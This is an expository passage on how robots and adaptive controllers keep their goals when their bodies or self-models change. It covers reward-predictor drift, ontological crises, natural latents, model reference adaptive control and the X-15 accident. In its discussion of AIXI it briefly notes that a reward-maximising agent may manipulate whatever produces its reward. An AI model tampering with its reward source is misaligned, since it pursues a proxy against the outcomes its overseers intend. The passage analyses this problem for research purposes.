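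Sometimes there is no such instrument. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026) gives the example of a machine digging lunar soil. In simulation, a program can compute the reward from the positions and speeds of millions of particles. On the Moon, estimating the volume of soil dug and dust thrown up would be difficult and unreliable.

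### Learned reward predictors under retraining

An engineer who expects rewards to be unavailable after deployment can train a network in advance to predict them. But the predictor usually takes the world model's internal state as its input, and relearning the body changes the network that produces that state.

Suppose a robot's internal state is a pair of numbers, closeness to the target and tilt, and the reward predictor outputs the first. When the state is (0.9, 0.2), the predicted reward is 0.9. Retraining the self-model could swap the two numbers without making its predictions of the sensor readings any worse. The same situation would then be stored as (0.2, 0.9). The reward predictor's weights would be unchanged, so it would still output the first number, but that number would now be tilt, and the predicted reward would be 0.2. A policy that maximises this output would learn to tilt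 the robot.

Orsula and colleagues tested a predictor of this kind on damaged robots. They used DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that trains its policy on experience generated by a world model. After 20 million steps of training on intact robots in simulation, they damaged the robots and gave each one 60 minutes to adapt without rewards. A rover had a locked front wheel, a spacecraft had lost three of its twelve thrusters, and an arm had a screwdriver mount bent by 15 degrees. The researchers froze the reward predictor and the encoder, the network that turns sensor readings into internal states, and retrained only the part of the world model that predicts how states change.

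The original policies failed badly on all three robots. The adapting agents recovered quickly at first, but they never matched agents that still received true rewards. The adapting agents' performance later became erratic and declined, especially on the spacecraft and the screwdriver. Orsula and colleagues think the internal states probably drifted from those the predictor was trained on.

The equations of DreamerV3 show how this could happen despite the freezing. The state has two parts, a running summary of the past, hₜ, and a description of the present, zₜ:

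hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action;

zₜ comes from the encoder, given hₜ and the current sensor readings;

the predicted reward comes from hₜ and zₜ.

Retraining f changed the summary hₜ, which feeds both the frozen encoder and the frozen reward predictor. Even when a network's weights are frozen, what its outputs mean can drift if its inputs come from a network that is still learning. This drift is an inference, since the paper reports performance in simulation over three runs per task and no direct measurement of the internal states.

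The bent screwdriver may also have caused a different problem. The arm's agent received its own joint readings and the position of the bolt. If the reward predictor had learned to infer the tip's position from the joint angles, it would have kept predicting high reward whenever a straight screwdriver would have lined up with the bolt. With a 20 cm tool, a 15-degree bend puts the tip about 5 cm from where a straight tool's tip would be. Even perfectly stable internal states would not prevent this mistake, because the predictor's measure of success would still depend on the old body, just as the cart's goal did when the engineer stored it as a number of wheel turns.

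Training the reward predictor along with everything else avoids the drift, if it has rewards to learn from. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained a DreamerV3 agent on four small grid-world tasks in sequence and kept all its past experience, including rewards, for continued training. Nijjer tested whether the reward predictor forgot an earlier task by comparing its average output at moments of success with its average output at moments that earned nothing. On the task that the agent always forgot how to perform, the gap at the end was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its original size in three runs, so the predictor had adjusted to the changing internal states.

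Frozen components performed poorly once the world model had changed. When Nijjer froze a policy that had mastered one task and kept training the world model, the policy's score on that task fell to 0.00, 0.00 and 0.07. The agent's body never changed in these experiments, so they isolate the effect of retraining the representation.

Old experience can mislead a damaged robot because it shows how the old body moved. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, halved the motor strength of a simulated walker and compared an agent that kept its old data with one that discarded nearly all of it at the change. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, the agent that kept its data averaged a return of 173, while the other averaged 467. Keeping the data worked better after milder changes. When gravity rose by half, the agent that kept its data recovered to about 900, while the other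 levelled off at about 716.

Old data can hinder relearning of the body and still be the only record of what earned reward. Both of Yang's agents kept receiving rewards after the change, as did the agents of Domberg and Schildbach, who also excluded earlier data from retraining. Continued rewards also allow a reward predictor to be checked. Domberg and Schildbach tracked the gap between predicted and actual reward separately from errors in predicted observations, because observation errors alone do not show whether a change affects the task. If a robot receives no rewards after the change, its designer has no new data for training the reward predictor and cannot check it this way. The designer could perhaps discard old movements when retraining the dynamics model and keep old rewards for the reward predictor, but in DreamerV3 the two share a network that would still have to process the old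 body's movements.

Yang kept the learned encoder, reasoning that a sudden shift in dynamics changes how states evolve but not how observations relate to states. This assumption is reasonable for weak motors or stronger gravity, but it does not hold for a new camera or for a bent tool whose position the agent infers from its joints.

Drift does not always destroy the information a predictor needs. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) studied linear probes, which are simple formulas that extract a particular fact from a language model's internal state. After the model had trained for 1,500 more steps, probes fitted to the earlier version performed at about chance. Dingeto then ran the same inputs through the old and new models and, without using labels, fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from one set of internal states to the other. With this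 map, the old probes worked as well as before in all nine cases. A robot that saved a copy of its old network could in principle do the same for its reward predictor, using recorded sensor readings as the shared inputs.

Some representations also survive retraining well enough without repair. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes built on a base model still work on its distilled version, and reviews earlier work in which tools built on a base model often, but not always, worked on its fine-tuned version. How much a representation changes evidently depends on the training, so a designer has to test an old predictor after each round of relearning.

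Joint training can also fail. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot learns its reward by comparing demonstrations with its own behaviour. When the researchers let the reward and value losses shape the encoder too, the internal states collapsed in four of five runs. During a collapse, the learned reward could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and total successes fell by more than half. Joint training may have been riskier here because the reward was still changing, whereas Nijjer's predictor learned from fixed, recorded rewards.

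*BIFROST* (2026) avoids drift by training the representation first and then freezing it. The method trains one encoder to give equivalent situations the same internal state in two different observation domains. With the encoder frozen, it trains a policy in one domain using a learned reward predictor, and the policy runs in the other domain with no further learning. The representation the predictor depends on stays fixed, but the encoder has to cover both domains before deployment, which cannot be done in advance for unexpected damage.

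### When the goal's variables disappear

In all these cases, the quantity the goal refers to still exists, and the agent only has to find it. After a structural change, the new model may not contain that quantity. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects a model uses to describe the world, and the crisis occurs when an agent replaces its ontology while its goal still refers to the old one. Suppose an agent that models the world with classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it no longer has the terms to compute its utility.

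One way around the crisis is to define goals over sensor readings alone. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this by maximising the numbers in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because reward is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and an agent may try to manipulate whatever produces it. A changing body adds another problem, because goals over sensor readings survive a change of ontology when the set of possible readings stays the same, but a new sensor changes that set.

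de Blanc instead translates the goal. Let U be the utility function on the old states. A map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new utility function is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U":

(U∘φ)(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state).

If a new state corresponds half to an old state worth 1 and half to one worth 0, it is worth 0.5.

Choosing φ is the hard part. De Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the states are labeled, and to be close to a one-to-one match when the models are nearly identical. To find φ, the agent also needs a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let either model stand in for the other. For example, translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there and translating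 the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The two models' predictions of what the sensors will show should also match after translation.

The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For probability distributions p and q it is D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. Write T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for the matrices that show where action x leads in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ for the matrices that show which sensor readings each state produces. Applied to matrices, D adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

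Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The terms in the square brackets compare predictions of movement, and the last two compare predictions of sensor readings. (The sensor terms here follow the paper's description in words, because the matrices in its printed formula do not have matching dimensions.)

### Four cells become five

de Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. A search from random starting points found several locally best solutions, and the best after ten runs gave this map:

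| New cell | Matching old cells | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal had been old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal stays at the right end, as most people would expect, because of the sensors. If φ matched new cell 4 to old cell 4, the old model would predict a "right end" reading where the new model predicts "neither", and the penalty would be infinite.

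The two models agree less well in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent is in new cell 3 and moves right. Under the new model, it always ends up in new cell 4. Under the old model, it starts in old cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability and moves to old cell 3 or 4, which translates back to new cell 4 with a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36. The remaining probability goes to new cells 3 and 5. The goal is preserved because it is at a location where the two models agree almost perfectly.

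The last column applies the same map to a different goal. Old cell 3 was both the third cell from the left and the second from the right. These descriptions now refer to different cells, and the map gives full value to the second from the right and about half to the third from the left. Nothing in the old goal supports favouring the second from the right. If the programmer had wanted the agent in the third cell from the left because a charger was there, the translated goal would send it to the wrong cell.

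### When the sensors and motors change too

The corridor agent learns that the world differs from its old model, but its body stays the same. The formula depends on the body staying the same because it compares what "left" does in the old model with what "left" does in the new one. An agent with new sensors and motors, a case de Blanc did not resolve, may have no action that corresponds to the old "left".

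Suppose the agent in the corridor gets a new body with motor commands x and y and sensor readings a, b and c, and has no record of how they relate to the old ones. It soon learns that x and y move it in opposite directions and that a appears at one end and c at the other. It can now match x with "left" and a with "left end", or x with "right" and a with "right end". A corridor and its mirror image have the same structure, so both matchings score equally well, but one of them puts the goal at the wrong end. More exploration will not show which matching is correct, because the agent's new model is already accurate. A single surviving link, such as one old sensor that still works, would be enough.

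Keeping the same command symbols does not help if their effects have changed. Suppose a repair crosses two wires, so that the command "left" now moves the agent right, and the agent relearns this correctly. The sensor terms then favour matching each end of the corridor with itself, while the movement terms favour matching it with the opposite end. Any map that sends each cell to a single cell gets an infinite penalty, so the search can return only a blurred compromise that weakens the goal. A person would see that the corridor is the same and only the wires are crossed, but the method cannot account for this because it treats the meaning of the motor commands as fixed.

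Even when the body is unchanged, the method is, by de Blanc's description, ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models. It also needs complete descriptions of both models, which a robot does not have while it is relearning.

### Later ways to translate between models

Some robot-learning methods handle bodies whose states and actions do differ. *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning* (2024) learns maps from each body's states and actions into one shared space. A policy trained in that space can then run on either body. The method assumes that one underlying task can reproduce the dynamics and rewards of both bodies. It also needs expert demonstrations of some simple tasks on each body. These demonstrations supply the links that the corridor agent lacked. A factory that replaces one robot model with another could record them,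 but a robot that breaks a leg in the field has no expert to demonstrate walking with that particular damage.

An extension in *Learning Action Translator for Meta Reinforcement Learning on Sparse-Reward Tasks* (2022) uses reward to link two tasks. It looks for situation-action pairs across the tasks that earn the same reward and lead to matching next situations. The method assumes that the agent can already read its reward on the new body, so the method can transfer a skill but cannot recover a lost goal.

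Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approached the problem from the other side. They asked which variables in one model are certain to have a counterpart in another, whatever form the other model takes. Two conditions turn out to be both necessary and sufficient. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable Λ that the old model uses to explain them:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
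- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ is enough on its own to determine Λ.

Temperature is the standard example. Two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one portion give no information about those in the other. In the proof, X₁ and X₂ both carry the information in Λ, so if the new model also has a hidden variable that accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, that variable must carry Λ as well. An agent that defines its goal by temperature, and not by the movement of atoms, can therefore expect to find temperature in its new physics.

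The result tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and Λ is the side that came up more often. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that any perfect mediator, such as the coin's bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ.

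For an agent with a changed body, the restrictive assumption is that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. The agent relearned its self-model because the old one made wrong predictions, so the guarantee can cover only things that both models still predict alike, such as the readings of two thermometers in a room, and not how far a wheel turn carries the cart. Redundancy also matters in practice, because a goal that depends on one joint angle, measured by one sensor, has no second source if that sensor breaks. The theorem proves that a translation exists but does not provide one. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which variables in the two models correspond.

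### Goals defined at a high level

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that ontological crises may be less threatening than they look, because the things people value seem to exist only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs. People do not define their values in terms of atoms and quarks, so they can keep those values when their knowledge of physics changes radically. For example, someone who wanted a warm room before learning quantum mechanics still wants one afterwards.

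The argument applies well to bodily damage. The goal "deliver the parcel to the door" does not refer to legs, motors or joint angles, so a robot can relearn all of these without revising it. The recovery experiments had the same advantage because their measure of success was distance travelled. But the robot must still connect its new low-level model to the high-level one. If a fall has twisted its camera, it has to relearn which images show a parcel at the door. Until it does, its goal is intact, but it may misjudge whether it has delivered the parcel. Demski and Garrabrant themselves note that models at different levels do not match perfectly and may contradict each other.

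They add in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens to values when the high level changes radically. A new body can cause such a change when the goal's high-level terms refer to the agent itself. Suppose an operator tells a program to use no more than one hour of computing, and then moves it from one machine to a hundred. On one machine, an hour by the clock and an hour of total machine time were the same. On a hundred, the first reading allows a hundred times as much computing as the second. The program can learn everything about its new hardware and still not know which limit the operator meant, because both readings fit everything that happened on the old machine.

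## Adaptive control: pursuing a fixed target while the model is being learned

In adaptive control, the target is an external command signal in the same units as a sensor reading, so nobody has to translate it into a new self-model. Control theorists have proved that the machine can reach this target while its self-model is still wrong, but the proofs assume conditions that damage sometimes violates.

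### A machine that imitates a model

The standard method is model reference adaptive control. Suppose an aircraft's pitch rate x, the speed at which its nose rises, changes according to

dx/dt = ax + bu,

where u is the elevator setting, b is the strength of the elevator, and a describes what the aircraft does with the elevator centred. Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. The designer also writes down a reference model, an imaginary aircraft that responds ideally to a commanded pitch rate r:

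dxₘ/dt = −aₘxₘ + aₘr.

With aₘ = 2, the imaginary aircraft covers about 63% of the distance to a new command in half a second. The objective is to make x follow xₘ, and the adaptation changes neither r nor the reference model.

The controller sets u = kₓx + kᵣr. A designer who knew a and b could make the aircraft identical to the reference model by choosing

kₓ = −(a + aₘ)/b and kᵣ = aₘ/b.

For a = 1, b = 2 and aₘ = 2, these ideal gains are kₓ = −1.5 and kᵣ = 1. When a and b are unknown, the controller must adjust its gains using the error e = x − xₘ.

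In 1958, Whitaker and colleagues proposed an early adaptive control method, the "MIT rule", which moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared error. As Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, the rule could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement of the error. Later researchers started by choosing a Lyapunov function, a quantity that resembles stored energy, and then derived an update rule that makes that quantity decrease.

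### Why the tracking error disappears

Write k̃ₓ and k̃ᵣ for the differences between the current gains and the ideal ones. Subtracting the reference model from the plant gives

de/dt = −aₘe + b(k̃ₓx + k̃ᵣr).

The update laws are

dkₓ/dt = −γ sgn(b) e x and dkᵣ/dt = −γ sgn(b) e r,

where γ is a positive learning rate and sgn(b) is +1 or −1, the sign of b. If b is positive and the nose is rising faster than it should, the first law lowers kₓ, which lowers the elevator setting. The Lyapunov function is

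V = e²/2 + |b|(k̃ₓ² + k̃ᵣ²)/(2γ).

As time passes, the first term of V changes at the rate −aₘe² + be(k̃ₓx + k̃ᵣr). The second changes at the rate −be(k̃ₓx + k̃ᵣr), because |b| times sgn(b) is b. The unknown parts cancel, leaving

dV/dt = −aₘe².

V therefore never rises, so the error and the gains stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of aₘe² over all time cannot exceed V's starting value. If the command is bounded, so is the rate at which e changes. Together with the finite integral, this means e must shrink to zero.

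Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, give the same result for machines with many state variables, along with a limit on the error at every moment. For the aircraft, the limit is

|e(t)| ≤ √( e(0)² + |b|(k̃ₓ(0)² + k̃ᵣ(0)²)/γ ).

This bounds the tracking error, but keeping the aircraft inside a safe set in the meantime takes further machinery.

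The gain errors do not appear in dV/dt, so V stops falling once e reaches zero, however wrong the gains still are. The proof shows that the aircraft will do what the pilot commands, but not that the controller will learn the correct gains.

### The right pitch rate from the wrong self-model

Suppose damage halves the elevator's strength, so that b drops from 2 to 1. With the old gains, the aircraft obeys dx/dt = −0.5x + r and settles at twice the commanded pitch rate. A weaker elevator produces a larger response here because the elevator mainly counteracts the aircraft's own tendency to pitch up. If b drops to 0.5, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.25x + 0.5r, and the pitch rate grows without limit.

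After the halving, more than one pair of gains meets a constant command:

| Gains (kₓ, kᵣ) with b = 1 | Motion | Settles at, for a command of 1 | Time to cover 63% of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, 1), the old gains | dx/dt = −0.5x + r | 2 | 2 s |
| (−2, 1) | dx/dt = −x + r | 1 | 1 s |
| (−3, 2), the new ideal gains | dx/dt = −2x + 2r | 1 | 0.5 s |

The formulas for the ideal gains can be inverted to give the self-model that each pair of gains implies. The gains (−2, 1) would be ideal for an aircraft with a = 2 and b = 2, but the real one has a = 1 and b = 1. At a steady pitch rate, ax + bu = 0, so the elevator setting for a given pitch rate depends only on the ratio a/b, which is 1 for both aircraft. No amount of steady flight can therefore distinguish them, just as the cart's turn counter could not reveal the radius of its wheels. The two self-models do make different predictions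 in other situations. For example, with the elevator centred, the false one predicts that a pitch rate will grow 7.4-fold in a second, while the true figure is 2.7.

Adaptation can move a gain away from its ideal value. Starting from the old gains, with a constant command of 1 and slow learning, the update laws take the aircraft's gains to about (−1.79, 0.79). The gain kᵣ has fallen from 1, when it should have risen to 2. The pitch rate is still exactly right, and V has decreased throughout.

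*Persistent excitation* is the condition that rules this out. As *Model-free Continuation of Periodic Orbits in Certain Nonlinear Systems* (2022) defines it, one collects the signals that multiply the unknown quantities into a vector φ, which for the aircraft is (x, r). There must be a window length T and a positive number α such that the smallest eigenvalue of

∫ φφᵀ dτ, taken from t to t + T,

is at least α for every t. The smallest eigenvalue measures how strongly the movement tests the combination of gains that it tests least. Under a constant command of 1, φ settles at (1, 1) and the eigenvalues are 2T and 0. The zero belongs to the direction (1, −1), which is precisely the difference between (−2, 1) and (−3, 2). If the command is sin t and the aircraft follows its reference model, the smallest eigenvalue over one cycle is about 0.29. Any error in the gains then shows up as a tracking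 error, and the update laws remove it.

*Memory-Based Data-Driven MRAC Architecture Ensuring Parameter Convergence* (2016) gives a rule of thumb that a command needs n distinct frequencies to identify 2n unknown parameters, so one sine wave is enough for the aircraft's two gains. This rule is for linear machines. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) notes that nonlinear machines have no comparably simple condition on the command, and that engineers usually use commands with many frequencies. In that paper, robots carry an object together, and even when their movement is varied enough, the proof shows only that the average of their parameter errors goes to zero. Each robot may therefore keep a wrong estimate while the object follows its path.

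A badly damaged machine poses a further difficulty. The designer chooses the command, but learning requires the machine's actual motion to vary. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (2015) proves that a varied reference trajectory guarantees only a weak form of excitation in the plant, whose strength depends on the size of the initial errors. A designer therefore cannot promise the same speed of learning for every degree of damage.

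Some newer controllers need varied movement only for a limited period. The convergence condition in *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) implies *finite excitation*, which a stretch of varied data can satisfy, but does not require the movement to stay varied afterward. Disturbances in the data leave a corresponding error in the learned gains.

### Certainty equivalence and dual control

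A controller can also estimate a and b explicitly and calculate the ideal gains as if the estimates were the true values, an approach called certainty equivalence. As with the self-modelling robots, the objective stays separate from the self-model. But the method ignores how uncertain the estimates are.

Suppose the aircraft must raise its pitch rate by 1 in a single step, and a setting u raises it by bu. The best estimate of b is 1, with a standard deviation of σ. A certainty-equivalent controller chooses u = 1 whatever σ is. A controller that minimises the expected squared miss, (1 − u)² + σ²u², chooses

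u = 1/(1 + σ²).

That gives 0.8 when σ is 0.5 and only 0.2 when σ is 2. The controller moves its elevator less when it is more uncertain about the effect, which is sensible but also makes the effect harder to measure. If random noise of about 0.1 affects the result, the controller can estimate b to within about 0.1 from a step with u = 1, but only to within about 0.5 from a step with u = 0.2.

Alexander Feldbaum drew attention to this conflict in 1960 under the name *dual control*. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the best action under uncertainty combines probing, which improves the self-model, with caution, which keeps the machine stable. Too much of either damages the other, and they call finding the right mix the grand goal of the field. Neither certainty equivalence nor the update laws above include a reason to probe, so any variety has to come from the pilot's commands.

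The damage-recovery robots handled the same tradeoff more crudely. Bongard and colleagues' robot did all its probing before it walked, and Kim's robots lost performance by probing. An agent concerned only with its immediate target has a reason to stop probing altogether.

### What the proof takes for granted

The cancellation in the proof requires the plant to have the assumed form. In the "ideal case" described in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), the designer of a controller that adapts its gains directly must know the delay before an input takes effect, an upper limit on the complexity of the plant's equations, and the sign of b. The parameter values can be unknown. Damage that adds a new vibration or a longer delay changes the plant's structure, so the proof does not cover it.

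The proof also leaves out disturbances. If a gust adds a term d to the plant's equation, the result becomes

dV/dt = −aₘe² + ed.

For gusts no larger than 0.2 and aₘ = 2, V is certain to fall only while the error exceeds 0.1. When the error is smaller, V can rise, and the gains can drift a long way while the pitch rate looks almost perfect.

The ideal gains must also stay constant or change slowly compared with the learning. When damage halves b, they jump from (−1.5, 1) to (−3, 2). With γ = 1, V jumps from 0 to about 1.6 for an aircraft that was flying perfectly. After one such jump, the proof still holds from the new value of V. If the gains jump again before V has fallen, the machine may never settle, so abrupt or repeated damage needs a separate analysis.

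Another assumption is easy to miss because it concerns the goal. The proof takes the measurement of x at face value. Suppose the elevator is undamaged but a fault makes the pitch sensor read y = 0.5x. The reading then obeys

dy/dt = ay + 0.5bu,

which is exactly the equation for a healthy sensor and a half-strength elevator. Apart from a jump in the reading when the fault occurs, the controller receives the same data in both cases and makes the same adjustments, and the theorem holds in both. With the weak elevator, the aircraft reaches the commanded pitch rate. With the faulty sensor, the reading reaches it and the aircraft pitches at twice the commanded rate. In the terms used for the carts, the specification has survived and its reference has not. Telling the cases apart takes an independent measurement.

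### A reversed actuator

Suppose a repair crew connects the elevator the wrong way round, so that b changes from 2 to −2. The old gains now give dx/dt = 4x − 2r, and the pitch rate runs away. The ideal gains have become (1.5, −1), but update laws that still assume a positive b move away from them. When the nose rises too fast they lower kₓ, and since the aircraft's growth rate is now 1 − 2kₓ, lowering kₓ makes it grow faster. In the proof, the two terms that used to cancel add up:

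dV/dt = −aₘe² + 2be(k̃ₓx + k̃ᵣr).

The last term can be positive and large. De Blanc's corridor agent, whose wires were crossed, could relearn what its commands did but not where its goal was. Here the goal is clear, but learning drives the aircraft away from it.

Roger Nussbaum found a reply in 1983. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, describe the simplest version, which brings x to zero without knowing the sign of b:

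u = N(k)x, dk/dt = x², with, for example, N(k) = k sin √k.

The number k rises while x is not zero. As it rises, N(k) swings between positive and negative values, and each swing is larger than the last. The sign of b determines whether the positive or the negative swings stabilise the plant. Eventually a swing in the right direction is large enough to bring x to zero, and k stops rising.

However, the controller may push in the wrong direction first. Suppose the undamaged aircraft, with a = 1 and b = 2, starts at x = 1 and k = 0. N(k) is positive, which is the wrong sign for this aircraft, until k reaches π² ≈ 9.87. Solving the equations shows that x reaches almost 11 before the controller turns it back. The theorem guarantees that x ends at zero, but a real aircraft might break up before then.

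*Extended Version of "Distributed Adaptive Resilient Consensus Control"* (2025) reports that ordinary Nussbaum functions can also fail when several actuators have unknown signs that may differ, and instead uses functions whose swings grow exponentially. *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024) reports that the Nussbaum approach can perform poorly if the sign keeps changing, and develops a controller with switching logic for such cases.

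The sign of b does not always matter so much. Berger and colleagues construct a nonlinear plant that both a feedback law and its exact reverse bring to zero. They acknowledge that the plant may look artificial, but its purpose is to show that such plants can exist.

### The Rohrs counterexamples

In the early 1980s, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed that an adaptive controller could fail if the designer's model left out fast dynamics in the system, even when b was constant and had the expected sign.

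Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, reran one of the examples with a single adaptive gain. The nominal plant is dx/dt = −x + 2u, which is stable without any control, and the reference model is dxₘ/dt = −3xₘ + 3r. The ideal feedback gain is −1, and the gain starts nearby, at −0.65. But the command u reaches the plant through a heavily damped actuator that the design ignores, with the transfer function

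229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The reference command is r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), a small constant plus an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second.

At that frequency, the nominal plant's output trails its input by 86 degrees. The neglected actuator adds 94 degrees, for a total of 180, so the plant's output falls as its input rises. For this part of the command, a machine with a positive b behaves like one with a reversed actuator. No feedback gain removes the error, and the update law keeps pushing the gain in the same direction. The real loop is stable only while the gain stays above about −17. In the simulation with no limit on the gain, every signal became unstable.

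The command was varied enough to satisfy the frequency-counting rule, but it oscillated at a frequency where the self-model was wrong, so more excitation of the same kind would not have helped. A defender of adaptive control could reply that nobody should ask a machine to follow a command several times faster than its reference model can respond. The simulations give some support to this reply, since with an oscillation of 8 radians per second, the error stayed below 1 and the gain needed no limit. However, damage may slow a machine's neglected dynamics, and its designer will not know in advance which frequencies have become dangerous.

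Hussain and colleagues' remedy is *projection*, which slows the gain as it approaches a limit and stops it from crossing. They limited the gain's magnitude to 16.7, just inside the stable range. The gain then drifted for 1,377.5 seconds (about 23 minutes) of simulated time before it reached the limiting region and stayed there. They prove that the signals remain bounded for any bounded command if the neglected dynamics belong to a certain class. This does not guarantee that the system reaches its target. Under a constant command of 10, the gain cycled in and out of the limiting region indefinitely.

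The limit depends on the body. If a repair doubled the plant's input strength from 2 to 4, the loop would be stable only for gains above about −8.5, so a limit of 16.7 would allow gains that destabilise it. A designer who protects learning with a fixed limit builds in an assumption about the old body, as with the cart's speed limit in turns per second.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of the X-15-3 as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

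NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the MH-96, which compared the aircraft's pitch and roll rates with reference models and multiplied each difference by a variable gain. It raised each gain until the system began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It did not estimate the aircraft's properties, and its designers had no proof of stability. The high gain made the aircraft follow its reference model closely as it passed from near-vacuum into dense air. Pilots found the MH-96 better than the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere.

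The MH-96 also had known weaknesses. Slack in the mechanical controls could hide the oscillation that was supposed to lower the gain, so the gain sometimes stayed at its maximum while the air thickened and the control surfaces became more effective. On two flights, a command given while the gain was too high drove the actuators to their maximum speed. The large signals masked the oscillation, and the gain rose further. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, the pilot briefly lost roll control.

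On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams launched from a B-52 at 45,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The aircraft launches with all systems operating normally |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wing-tip experiment begins arcing, which disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
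| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40–10:32:00 | During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft begins a slow yaw to the right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted 45-degree dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drives the control surfaces back and forth at 26 degrees per second |
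| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft, but they say the arcing precipitated the accident, and they list several human and design failures. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment's motor. Ground controllers saw signs of trouble and kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. One cockpit instrument had two display modes, and Adams apparently mistook one for the other. He also seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

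*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) examines whether modern theory would have saved the aircraft. The researchers simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, spun and developed a limit cycle when flown with a reconstructed MH-96. It recovered and completed its manoeuvre when flown with an adaptive controller derived from a stability proof. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

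The simulation is good evidence that the MH-96 handled a loss of control effectiveness badly and that a later design handles it better, but the conclusion about every flight is too strong. The 80% loss stands in for a more complicated electrical fault. The simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin, and it did not include a pilot with a confusing display or ground controllers who failed to end the mission. The command signal passed through people and instruments that had stopped working properly, and a proof that a controller follows its command does not cover errors in the command.

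### Robust modifications and recent theory

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the replies to Rohrs and colleagues into those that kept the update law but required a persistently exciting command and those that changed the law. Besides projection, a common change is a *dead zone*, which stops the learning whenever the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain. For the aircraft in gusts of up to 0.2, learning stops when the error is below 0.1. This prevents the gains from drifting on noise, but the controller also no longer adapts to remove the last 0.1 of error.

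*Leakage* adds a steady pull towards zero:

dkₓ/dt = −γ(sgn(b) e x + σkₓ),

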